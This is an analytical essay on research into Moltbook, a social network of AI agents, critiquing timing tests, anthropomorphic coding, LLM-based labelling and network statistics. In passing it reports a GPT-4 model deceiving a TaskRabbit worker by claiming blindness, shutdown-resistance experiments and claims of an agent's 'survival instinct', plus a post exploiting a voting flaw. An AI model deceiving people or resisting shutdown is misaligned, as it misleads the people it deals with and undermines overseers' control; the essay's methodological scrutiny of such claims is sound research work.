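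The paper is also inconsistent elsewhere. Li writes in one place that no analysis by a language model was available for the extended data, and in another that a language model scored every post. In a note at the end, Li reports doing the work in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain. This is a reason to treat the percentages as provisional.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

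Without the other signals, the method relies mainly on the outage. Moltbook came back on 3 February with every key reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasons that owners who were actively directing their agents would do this first, while agents left to themselves would return only when somebody noticed they were disconnected. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

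This support is weaker than it looks because the outage itself can affect an account's score. If an account posted before the outage and again just after it, the outage counts as one of the gaps between its posts, and the examples above show that this one gap can make a perfectly regular agent score as irregular. Accounts that started later, or that stopped before the outage, don't have this gap. So the early returners would look more irregular than the rest even if nobody had been prompting them. Li could rule this out by scoring each account only on its posts from before the outage, but the paper doesn't report this check.

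The comparison figure is also out of date. Both percentages and the test statistic are the same as in the 7 February version, although Li had since changed how accounts qualify and how the score works. By the newer count, 54.8% of accounts overall are irregular, not 36.9%.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Li describes the restart in the opposite way. Li writes that 47.9% of accounts scored as autonomous between 3 and 6 February because agents on timers needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did. The two descriptions seem incompatible, since every agent had lost its key. Even if attentive owners did return first, they did not necessarily write their agents' posts. An owner might reconnect an agent within minutes and then leave it alone for a week.

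The timing of the shutdown is unclear. Li's methods section says the site was offline from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, or about 68 hours. The 44-hour figure requires a start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction. The site would have been offline all of 2 February in either case, but Lewis quotes a post from that day, Zerhoudi and colleagues see a burst of activity, and Li counts 101 comments from the bot farm. The outage may have been partial, or some of the timestamps may be wrong, and either problem would make a before-and-after comparison less reliable.

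### Six viral phenomena

Li's paper became well known for the claim that no viral phenomenon on Moltbook began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li searched for keywords connected with six viral phenomena, found the earliest match for each and looked up the timing of its author's posts. Li also compared how common each phenomenon was before the breach and after the restart, reasoning that material that depended on human effort would fade once owners had to reconnect.

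| Phenomenon | Timing of first author | Fall in prevalence after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Probably human |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed (0.88) | 7.22-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by platform |
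| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Only four of the six first authors have a usable score. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). So even if the scores are correct, the absence of autonomous accounts among these four could easily be due to chance.

Li's classifications therefore depend heavily on how far prevalence fell. Li counts a phenomenon as probably human-driven if its prevalence more than halved, and classifies the anti-human manifestos this way even though the first account to post them was rated as mixed. But prevalence can also fall for other reasons. "My human" fell further than consciousness, religion or cryptocurrency, which Li attributes to a disruption of the platform's suggestions. Topics also go out of fashion, and new accounts with other interests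 joined after the restart. The keywords are broad as well. "Existence" counts towards consciousness and "humans are" towards anti-human content, so a post arguing that humans are wonderful would presumably be counted as anti-human.

The first consciousness post is a good test of the verdicts. Li describes it as a discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it typical of careful human composition. Its author seems to have been an agent called Dominus, judging by a title that Lewis cites. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published two comments 0.43 seconds apart, too fast for anyone to have typed the second, which was 601 characters long. The owner may still have asked for the post, but sophisticated prose is poor evidence of a human author on a site full of language models.

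Li also reports that 474 of the 629 accounts that scored as autonomous in the first ten days (75.4%) posted nothing in the extended period, and suggests that many were abandoned experiments. That is plausible, but the paper gives no matching figure for irregular accounts, so the inactivity may have little to do with autonomy. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 92.7% of all agents with at least five actions had stopped before the last two days of a 40-day period.

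Li is probably right that people were heavily involved in the most famous posts. Stewart's screenshots and the open database support this independently of the timing scores. The scores add little to that evidence, and the 54.8% figure should not be used as an estimate of how much of Moltbook was human.

### Is a post shaped by a persona file the agent's own?

Even with a perfect log of who or what triggered every post, researchers would still have to decide who produces an ordinary agent's posts, since the agent runs on a timer but follows a persona file that its owner wrote or approved. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that the owner is in control. Owners' files determine what agents believe, how they write and which topics they take up, which makes an agent more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor.

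Owners do seem to influence their agents. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 measures of topics, values, emotion and style, and found that agents resembled their own owners more than randomly chosen users. This held even for agents with no public biography. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents absorb their owners' habits through everyday use, without being configured to. But persona files are private, and an agent with no public biography may still have a long persona file. Luo and colleagues also argue that agents can't have influenced the owners' posts, because those came first. But they collected each owner's latest posts as of 7 February, ten days after the site opened, and did not exclude recent ones, so some may have been written after the agents became active.

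Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents rarely inherit their owners' identities. They found only a 1.9% overlap between the words agents and owners use to describe themselves. Both findings can be true, since an agent and its owner can share few words and still be more alike than an unrelated pair. Fixed prompts may also explain why agents are easy to recognise. In *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026), a classifier identified the author of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit.

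Persona files vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. At one extreme, an owner can dictate the exact wording of a post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces rules from the other extreme, which grant an agent called Maverick "FULL autonomy" and require it to take the initiative without waiting for human input. If Maverick starts a thread that nobody asked for, it is still following those rules.

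Timing doesn't show who decided what a post says. An agent called S1nth wrote that its owner had told it to go and post, then gone back to scrolling on his phone. If that is accurate, the owner chose when to post and the agent chose what to write, yet Li's method would treat the irregular timing as a sign of human influence. An agent that published its owner's exact words every four hours would pass as autonomous. Asking the agents doesn't help much either. One agent questioned for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) described itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice", but its persona file presumably shaped that answer too.

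Whether the post is the agent's own depends on why one wants to know. An owner who wrote a persona file to promote a scam is still to blame for it, even if the agent wrote the post. For deciding whether agents form a social system, it matters more whether the post would have been different if other agents had written something else. An agent with a persona file can still be influenced by other agents' posts, and the file may even determine which ones it reacts to.

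In one case from Lewis's study, the owner's influence is fairly easy to separate from that of other agents. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust between agents, and its owner had it building a security tool for communication between agents. That job is enough to explain the topic. But on 4 February another agent falsely announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its protocol, and six minutes later eudaemon_0 published a denial. Unless the owner stepped in during those six minutes, the denial was a response to the other agent's post, regardless of who wrote the persona file.

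## How do observers read their own expectations into what agents write?

A reader who says that eudaemon_0 denied the merger to protect its reputation is supplying that motive, based on why a person would have written such a post. An agent with a standing instruction to correct errors might have written the same denial.

Projection here means reading into an agent's output what one expects to find there, such as a motive or a social role. A projected motive may be real, but the observer would have found it whether or not the agent had it, so finding it is no evidence that the agent does.

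### Persons in a film of shapes

People project human qualities onto things much simpler than a fluent post. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one student gave an almost entirely geometrical description, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman.

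Another 36 students had instructions to treat the shapes as people and answer ten questions about them. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar. Their descriptions had some basis in what they saw, since the large triangle did most of the hitting and ended by pinning the small one to the wall. But the questions also contributed, because it is hard to answer "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" without describing the triangle as a person.

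Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to a final group of 44. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more than those of people who watched it forwards, and they agreed much less about who the characters were. In one story, a prisoner escapes his executioner, and in another, Man struggles with Woman, Evil and Fate.

People made the film by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures. Their list of scenes includes a fight and a chase, so viewers who saw the triangle as a bully were mistaken about the triangle but probably close to what the film-makers had in mind. A reader who finds resentment in an agent's post may likewise be picking up something real that came from the owner who wrote the persona file.

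Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, tried to explain why people anthropomorphise (attribute humanlike traits, motives or emotions to nonhuman things) on some occasions and not on others. They name three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know most about human beings, and they apply that knowledge when it comes readily to mind and seems to fit.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to explain and predict what is around them, and a humanlike motive often gives them a quick way to do it.
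- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack social connection are more likely to find it in nonhuman things.

The first factor is strong on Moltbook because the posts are in the first person and full of greetings, names and opinions. A researcher faced with 100,000 strange posts also has a strong motive to explain them. Sociality probably matters more among people who live with an agent. Borges and Gill (2026) report in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* that after Borges added his personal agent, Liv, to his friends' group chats, one friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby.

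Experience with computers may make people less likely to treat them socially. Borges and Gill cite a 2023 attempt to repeat a well-known 1990s experiment in which people applied social norms to desktop computers. The effect did not reappear. They infer that it now takes more, such as a name, a phone number and a place in the group chat, to trigger a social response.

### What the apes were signing

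Researchers who study animal behaviour have a rule against over-interpretation, known as Morgan's canon. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. The rule did not prevent one of psychology's best-known disappointments.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use the story of a chimpanzee named Washoe to warn researchers who study "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began to raise Washoe much as they would a child, and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have invented a compound word. But she could have been naming the water and the bird separately, and nobody had worked out how often such pairs would occur by chance.

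The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He documented Nim's sessions in full, reviewed the videos and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a jumble of 16 signs requesting an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on scheming: anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory and mental vocabulary the findings don't justify. They don't claim that scheming is impossible. Their criticisms apply readily to Moltbook, though the comparison with apes has limits. Nim's trainers gave cues by accident, whereas an agent's owner gives them deliberately, in files that outsiders can't read. Terrace could also suggest that Nim was signing almost at random, which nobody thinks about agents.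 But mundane explanations (instructions, recent input and patterns from training) could account for even very sophisticated posts.

It is also unclear what counts as "lower" in a language model. Continuing the style of a thread and working out what other agents expect both happen in the same network, and no accepted scale ranks one below the other. Morgan later added that his canon doesn't exclude a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. There is plenty of evidence that language models have complex abilities, but Summerfield and colleagues separate capability from propensity. A model that can reason about others' expectations when asked may not have done so in a particular post.

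### Which posts people notice

Most people encountered Moltbook through screenshots. Harlan Stewart traced three that purported to show agents discussing private communication, and two of them led back to people marketing messaging apps for AI.

Genuine screenshots can mislead too, because people share the startling ones. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,485 posts from the site's first nine days. If one post in a thousand sounded like a plot against humanity by chance, there would be about 137 of them, enough to supply weeks of news stories. Using keywords, the researchers counted 646 anti-human posts and 13,644 pro-human ones.

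Choosing posts by popularity is almost as risky. The top-scoring post in the data, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, almost 27 times the number of agents in the dataset. Another post contained working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, so the top post's score may reflect that flaw more than what agents like.

A screenshot also leaves out whatever prompted the text. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a famous story in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

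Observers' expectations can change much faster than the evidence. Lewis observes that within days, technology news went from proclaiming that human-level AI had arrived on Moltbook to reporting that people could control the accounts. Many posts could have illustrated either story.

### Labels from human society

Zhang and colleagues report that agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. They reached this result by searching posts and comments for keywords in ten categories. They counted 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economy, then gave each category a "human parallel", such as political systems for governance and in-group bonding for tribal identity.

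A keyword search shows which words agents used, but not what they meant by them. The word "vote", for example, could appear in a constitution or in a complaint about the upvote button. Zhang and colleagues also found 2,411 copies of one message for minting a cryptocurrency token, posted under 136 agent names. Their method would presumably count each copy as economic activity, whose human parallel is "Markets & trade".

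They classified 74% of posts in a submolt for sport as safety-related, and 88% in one for creative projects. They conclude that concern about safety permeates the platform. It seems at least as likely that their safety categories, which include consciousness and ethics, are too broad.

The paper also divides the nine days into "tribal bonding" (days 1 and 2), "institution building" (days 3 and 4) and "stable society" (day 5 onwards). Mentions of identity were most common in the first two days, when agents were introducing themselves, as new members of any forum do. The "stable society" phase covers at most five days of data. If day 1 was 28 January, that phase began on 1 February, around the time Moltbook went offline.

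### Who does the coding?

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the author of the timing test) used software to group 106,136 posts into 150 topics. Two of the researchers then read each topic's keywords and some sample posts, and gave the topic a name. They called one "Agents Observing Sentience to Seek Karma Reinforcement", which includes a motive that no list of keywords could reveal. The two researchers report 100% agreement, but they reached it by discussing their differences, so it doesn't show that they would have chosen the same names independently.

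Li and colleagues labelled the emotion in each post with a classifier, a model that assigns the label it scores as most likely. It rated about 80% of posts neutral and 16% happy. Happy posts made up 44% of the theme covering greetings and community rituals and 46% of the theme about helping humans, but less than 12% of every other theme. In a typical example, a new agent announced it was "Happy to be here!" The researchers sensibly read this as a way of signalling participation, not as evidence of a bond between agents.

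Their abstract says that positive emotion appears "mainly" in greetings, which is slightly too strong. Multiplying each theme's share of happy posts by its number of posts puts about 7,400 of some 16,600 happy posts, or 44%, in the greetings theme.

How much anger a researcher finds in a forum can depend heavily on the classifier. Li and colleagues' classifier labelled 1.59% of posts as angry, or about 1,700 posts. Brach and colleagues found only 63 angry posts in a larger collection that covered more days. The two classifiers may offer different sets of labels, but a researcher could describe the same forum as almost free of anger or as having ten or more angry posts an hour, depending on the classifier.

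Language models increasingly do the more interpretive coding as well. Cha and Kim used Qwen3.5-397B to look for strong claims of collective identity among AI agents. They had planned to compare its decisions with posts coded by hand, but used a second model, Claude Sonnet, instead. In a test sample, Claude confirmed 19 of the 50 posts that Qwen had marked as strong claims and marked no others. At that rate, Claude would confirm about 30 of the 78 strong claims in the main analysis.

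Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the two models agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Qwen and Claude agreed on 68% of the test posts, and chance would produce about 49%, so kappa is 0.37. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cha and Kim describe this result as "fair" and treat it as a limit on their findings.

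Even with a higher kappa, both coders could have been reading their own expectations into the posts. Cha and Kim point out that both learned from text in which discussion of AI safety is overrepresented. Such training might lead an agent to write about threats and a coder to find them. Two models could then agree because of their shared training, just as a thousand copies of one model give the same answer. Human coders also project their expectations, but they are less likely to share the habits of the model that wrote the post.

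### Verbs

Some mental vocabulary is hard to avoid. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" to summarize their film, because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to follow. But a writer's choice of verb can also add an untested claim.

Cha and Kim say that they measure text and not inner experience, and they narrowed their paper's title in a later version. Yet that version still says that agents joined Moltbook "of their own accord", although owners sign them up. The phrase makes the site sound more like a voluntary association than their data does.

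Li and colleagues write that agents "suspended their operational routines" to question their own existence, but for an agent on a heartbeat, posting on Moltbook is one of those routines. They also see something like a "survival instinct" in agents that maintain their own scheduled tasks, and quote one that had checked its cron jobs and found seven. An agent whose timers fail can't do its owner's work, so it might check them for that reason alone. Li and colleagues say they are using Dennett's intentional stance, but that stance is justified only if it improves predictions. If the agent has a survival instinct, it should try to keep its timer running after its owner asks it to stop. If it switches the timer off, attributing a survival instinct to it hasn't improved the prediction.

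### Two descriptions of the lobster religion

Crustafarianism is a good case for comparing a social description with a plainer one. In social terms, agents founded a religion. Zhang and colleagues list its lobster god, its five Tenets, its hope of surviving through backups of SOUL.md, and its theology, in which consciousness is a kind of molting. They relate it to the sociologist Émile Durkheim's observation that groups create belief systems to give themselves shared meaning.

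In plainer terms, the platform's name and jokes are about lobsters, and the agents' persona file already has "soul" in its name. An account posts scripture, perhaps because its owner asked for it. Other agents fetch the post as part of their feed, and their base models, which were trained on a great deal of religious writing, continue in the same style. Some agents run the command to subscribe.

Zhang and colleagues' figures fit both descriptions. Crustafarianism had 153 posts, about 0.1% of their total, and 51 subscribers. A small sect might look like that, and so might a running joke. To choose between the descriptions, one would have to find cases where they predict different things:

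| What a researcher could do | Prediction if agents hold a shared religion | Prediction if they only continue the text in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Remove lobster posts from a member's feed and start a fresh session | The agent still refers to the Tenets | The lobster talk stops |
| Publish a new Tenet that contradicts the others | Members object or try to reconcile them | Replies are as approving as before |
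| Compare members with similar agents outside religious threads | Members back up their files more often | There is no difference |
| Announce a bread-baking club with five rules | It attracts less commitment than the religion | It gets much the same response |

None of these tests is decisive by itself. An agent might object to the new Tenet because its base model tends to point out contradictions, and it might keep mentioning lobsters because its owner put them in the persona file. An agent could also fit both descriptions, since a human congregation also consists partly of people who read texts and respond to them. If an agent saved the Tenets to its memory file and then followed them in unrelated threads, the religion would be affecting its behaviour through that file.

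### The opposite error

The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of anthropomorphism had led to another error, which he named "anthropodenial": rejecting in advance the possibility that animals share traits with humans. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that their mental processes are also similar. On this view, the simplest explanation can be the "higher" one that people following Morgan's canon would avoid.

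His argument doesn't carry over directly to agents, because it depends on common descent. Language models write like people because they learned from human writing. That explains the resemblance without assuming that models and people produce text in similar ways, but it doesn't rule that out. One good way to predict what people will write is to represent what they expect and want, and a network might learn to do that. Borges and Gill simply state that an agent has "no genuine interiority", which may be true, but their friends' chats couldn't have shown it to be false.

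Denial can also affect judgments about who wrote a post, as when Ning Li took polished prose as a sign of a human writer. A less obvious form of the same error is judging agents by the standard of human conversation. Zhang and colleagues describe agents' institutions in human terms, but then call the agents' interaction "structurally hollow", partly because threads on Moltbook never went deeper than four replies, while those on Reddit often exceed ten. The measurement is useful, but to call the interaction hollow is to assume that a real exchange has to look like a human one. An agent that runs every few hours, reads a whole thread at once and answers all of it in one comment has little reason to go back and forth.

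Agents may get much of what they take from one another without replying. An agent might read the guide to operating an Android phone that Willison picked out and follow it without commenting. The thread would stay shallow, but one agent's post would have changed what another does. Under the working definition of a social system, that change matters more than a long exchange of compliments. A test of conversational depth would miss it, just as it would miss the social organization of an ant colony.

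*Agents in the Wild* compares agents with human society throughout. Their vocabulary resembles that of a human society, which makes them look like one in the first half, but the second half makes this society look like an illusion because their threads don't resemble human threads. Neither comparison tests whether the agents would have acted differently without one another.

### How well the remedies work

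Researchers can fix their categories and predictions before they see the results, as Cha and Kim did. They predicted that posts about recognition of AI, such as benchmark releases, would produce claims about agents' status, but such claims were slightly less common there than in the comparison group (57% against 67%). Having registered the prediction, they reported that it had failed. They also kept a log of changes, including two revisions of their keyword lists. But a category fixed in advance can still be a bad one. Heider and Simmel wrote their questionnaire before the screening, and it treated a triangle as a person by asking what kind of person it was.

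Blind coding withholds information that might influence the coders. Cha and Kim's main coder was not fully blind, because it received each post with a label for the type of event. When it judged whether an identity claim was about a threat, its input might already include the label "security threat". The coder judged all 20 strong claims in the security-threat group to be about threats, and this was the only one of Cha and Kim's predictions about types of claim to survive statistical correction. Repeating the coding without the labels would take little work, although the posts themselves would still mention the breach or leak.

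It is hard to hide from coders that an agent wrote a text. Researchers could mix posts from Moltbook and Reddit and replace giveaway phrases such as "my human", but coders would probably still recognise many of the agents by their style. Asking coders to guess the source of each post would at least show how well the blinding had worked.

Cha and Kim used a negative control, a set of cases where the effect should be absent. They coded 300 posts unrelated to the events they were studying and found strong identity claims in 3.0% of them. The rate among posts about security threats was 4.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the control, 20 declarations of common identity in response to security threats might have seemed to show that the threats prompted them.

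A similar check would work for social labels. Researchers could shuffle the comments on Moltbook so that each appears under a post it wasn't written for, then ask coders to look for cooperation or emotional support. If the coders find as much of it in the shuffled threads as in the real ones, they are responding to the tone of individual comments. Researchers should compare how well the coders agree as well as how much they find, because nearly everyone still saw people in the reversed film, but their level of agreement changed.

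Writing down a rival description takes less effort than any of this, and it often suggests what to test next. Summerfield and colleagues apply the idea to experiments in which a model has to choose between finishing a task and obeying a command to shut down. They propose keeping the conflict but changing the story, by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the original result may reflect contradictory instructions rather than a special attachment to staying switched on. A researcher could run a similar test on the agent with seven cron jobs by giving it a list of its owner's dentist appointments to maintain and seeing whether it writes about them with the same urgency.

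## What do network statistics reveal about agents' interaction?

Researchers link one agent to another when the first comments on something the second wrote, then measure the shape of the network. A program can count these replies without anyone interpreting the posts, so network statistics avoid much of the projection behind labels such as "tribal bonding". The cause of the network's shape is harder to determine, because agents that ignore one another can produce several of the same patterns as a community.

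### The measures

- **Heavy-tailed activity.** Most accounts do very little and a few do an enormous amount. In a power law, one kind of heavy tail, the probability of a value *k* is proportional to *k*^−α, and a smaller α means more extreme cases.
- **Path length.** This is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs that have a route. Researchers usually ignore the direction of the links here.
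- **Clustering.** This measures how often two agents with a link to the same third agent also have a link to each other. The local version calculates a score for each agent and averages them. The global version pools all the cases, which gives more weight to agents with many contacts.
- **Reciprocity.** This is the share of directed links that have a matching link in the other direction. If *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 when agent *i* has replied to agent *j* and 0 otherwise, it equals Σ*a*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼᵢ / Σ*a*ᵢⱼ.
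- **Thread depth.** A direct reply to a post has depth 1, a reply to that reply has depth 2, and so on.

### Eight months of familiar curves

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents, up to 6 October 2026. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. The researchers compared these data with published results for human platforms and found many of the same regularities.

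Comments per post, for example, have a heavy tail. A power law fitted to them has an exponent of 2.22, compared with 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit. At that exponent, about one in 17 posts with at least 100 comments would reach 1,000, compared with roughly one in six on Reddit. However, a lognormal curve, which also has a long tail, fits the full period better than a power law. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers a 30-day sample, likewise found that the number of links per agent is very unequal but fits a power law poorly.

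De Marzo and colleagues also measured how attention fades. For each half-hour of a post's life, they divided the number of new comments by the total before it. The result fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as it had on Twitter. But this measure falls the same way when comments arrive at a steady rate. If a post gets one comment every half-hour, its total goes 1, 2, 3, 4, so the measure gives 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The resemblance to Twitter is therefore partly a product of the measure, and the result doesn't support their conclusion that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. Attention on Moltbook does fade, since most posts go quiet within hours and the fitted curve is somewhat steeper than steady commenting would produce (an exponent of −1.23 instead of −1).

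On Moltbook, upvotes rise as the number of comments to the power of 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes rise roughly in proportion to the number of comments.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- Large discussions don't attract a larger share of downvotes, which make up only 0.31% of all votes.
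- The exponent stays below 1 whether the author has low, middling or high standing on the site.
- Votes do arrive slightly before comments, but comparing posts at the same age doesn't remove the effect.
- Argumentative discussions don't get fewer upvotes than others of the same size.

A general reluctance to upvote wouldn't explain it either, because that would lower the votes at every size and leave the exponent at 1. The tests don't cover the voting fault that Zenity's auditors found, in which new votes removed earlier ones. Posts with the most voters would have lost the most votes, so the fault could explain part of the difference, depending on how long it lasted.

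All these results describe Moltbook after a large clean-up. The researchers excluded 33,578 posts that bots had flooded, which were only 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments. They also left posts with 100 or more comments out of their thread and timing analysis, because some stored threads may be incomplete. Removing the spam makes sense for a study of agents, but the resemblance to human forums holds only for the remaining data.

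### The first 3.5 days

Holtz examined more directly whether the activity was social by looking for three signs: agents replying to each other repeatedly, exchanges continuing below the first comment, and conversations lasting beyond one-off replies to prominent posts. Activity can look social without these signs when many accounts react separately to the same prominent post, or post in large volumes without getting any response.

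His data cover 6,159 agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. More than 97% of the agents belong to one connected network, the average path length is 2.91, and mean local clustering is 0.470. This combination of short paths and high local clustering is called a "small world" and is common in human social networks.

Comments had a mean depth of 1.07, and 93.5% received no reply. These figures largely measure the same thing, since about 7% of comments answered another comment and almost none went deeper. About a fifth of links had a link back (reciprocity of 0.197). Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%.

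Holtz leaves open whether this is a shallow imitation of human forums or a different way for agents to interact. He gives more weight to the conversations than to the network's large-scale structure, because small worlds also arise in many non-social networks.

### Short paths without exchange

Take 100 agents, three of which are popular. Each of the other 97 replies once to each of the three, and nobody answers. This makes 97 × 3 = 291 links, each joining two agents at a distance of 1. Every other pair is at a distance of 2, because any two of the 97 have a popular account in common, and any two popular accounts have a replier in common. There are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs altogether, so the average distance is

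(291 × 1 + 4,659 × 2) / 4,950 ≈ 1.94

By this measure, the 100 agents are closer together than those on Moltbook, but reciprocity is zero, and none of the 97 needs to have read anything the others wrote.

Clustering is also zero in this network, but it rises with three more links, if the first popular account comments on the other two and the second comments on the third. Each ordinary agent's three contacts are then all linked to one another, so its local clustering is 1, and the average across all 100 agents is 0.97. Global clustering is only 0.06, because the popular accounts have many contacts and most pairs of those contacts are not linked. Reciprocity is still zero. Holtz's network has a similar gap, with mean local clustering of 0.470 and global clustering of 0.043.

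The distances and clustering would be the same if every link were reversed, so that three busy accounts commented on everyone else's posts. Moltbook looks more like the reversed network. The median agent in Holtz's data received replies from six others but replied to only one, while a few accounts replied to a great many. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) tested how much the network depends on such accounts. Deleting the 1% of agents that commented on the most others reduced the largest connected group to 75% of the network. The figure was 98% after deleting the 1% that received comments from the most others, and 99% after deleting 1% at random. The short paths therefore run largely through prolific commenters, some of which are probably scripts.

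### Why the reciprocity figures differ

Holtz found reciprocity of 19.7%, while Zhang and colleagues found 4.1% over nine days. Their definitions are much the same. Both treat a comment on a post as a link to the post's author, and both calculate reciprocity as the share of links that are returned. Zhang and colleagues report 3,083 mutual pairs and 142,899 one-way pairs. Each mutual pair contains two links, so the share is 6,166 / (6,166 + 142,899), or 4.1%.

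Zhang and colleagues count a direct reply to a post as depth 0, while Holtz counts it as depth 1. On Holtz's scale, their mean depth is about 1.11, close to his 1.07, and the deepest comment in both datasets is at level 5.

Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap in reciprocity. Ten accounts wrote about 48% of the comments in Zhang and colleagues' data, and the busiest wrote 31,740. An account that comments on thousands of agents' posts creates thousands of links, but few of those agents comment back. Holtz's data end on 31 January, before the flood of 5 February that Li traced to four accounts.

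Missing comments probably also matter. Holtz's totals imply 6,899 mutual pairs in the first 3.5 days. Zhang and colleagues found fewer than half as many over a longer period that includes nearly all of his. Adding more days can't remove a mutual pair, so their archive must lack many early comments, unless the two studies processed the links differently in some unreported way. Zhang and colleagues also describe the site as growing from 149 agents on 30 January, but Holtz counted about 7,400 posts for that day.

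Gaps like these lower measured reciprocity even if the agents behave the same way. Suppose a crawl captures a random proportion *q* of all links. If a captured link has a link back, the chance that the crawl also captures that one is *q*, so measured reciprocity is *q* times the true value. If half the links were missing, a true figure of 20% would be measured as 10%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data cover a longer period, found reciprocity of 3.3%. Their crawl missed some nested comments, where most of an author's replies to commenters would be.

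| Study | Period | Comments collected | Mutual pairs | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 115,031 | 6,899 | 19.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 345,580 | 3,083 | 4.1% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 6.7 million | 18,855 | 3.3% |

### What would the numbers be without any exchange?

All three studies call their reciprocity rates low because rates on human platforms are usually higher. Holtz cites 30–70%. But his own figure of 19.7% is about a hundred times what chance would produce. Only 0.2% of the possible links in his network exist, so if the same number of links were placed at random, about 0.2% of them would have a link back.

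A completely random network is a weak baseline because it ignores how active each account is. Two agents that comment on nearly every post they see will eventually comment on each other's posts, even if neither is reacting to the other.

A rewired network is a better null model, meaning a version of the data without the effect of interest. To make one, a researcher takes two links, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends so that A links to D and C links to B. After many thousands of swaps, each agent still comments on and receives comments from as many others as before, but its partners are random. If a statistic stays the same after rewiring, the agents' activity and popularity are enough to explain it.

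*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares a network of 17,417 agents with rewired versions of it. The largest connected group was about the same size in the rewired versions, so its size is not evidence that agents choose particular partners. The real network had higher clustering, and its agents divided into more distinct groups. Something other than activity levels must therefore bring the same agents together. They could share an interest, or their timers could go off at similar hours so that they fetch the same feed.

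Hou and Ji also looked at sets of three agents. Sets with no links were more common than in the rewired networks, and nearly every pattern with links was rarer, including those with mutual links. This is hard to reconcile with their method. Rewiring keeps the number of links fixed, and each link belongs to the same number of sets, so if most patterns with links were rarer, a densely linked one would have to be more common. Alternatively, the comparison may have used networks with different numbers of links, since Hou and Ji counted these patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents. So their claim that reciprocity is lower than activity levels would predict needs checking.

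Zerhoudi and colleagues used a null model to test whether the 100 busiest agents post at random moments. They compared the gaps between the agents' actions with the gaps that a single random process would produce, and the data didn't fit. But they pooled agents with very different posting rates, and that pool would fail the test even if every agent acted at random moments. The rapid bursts in the same data, with 26% of gaps shorter than a second, are better evidence of automation.

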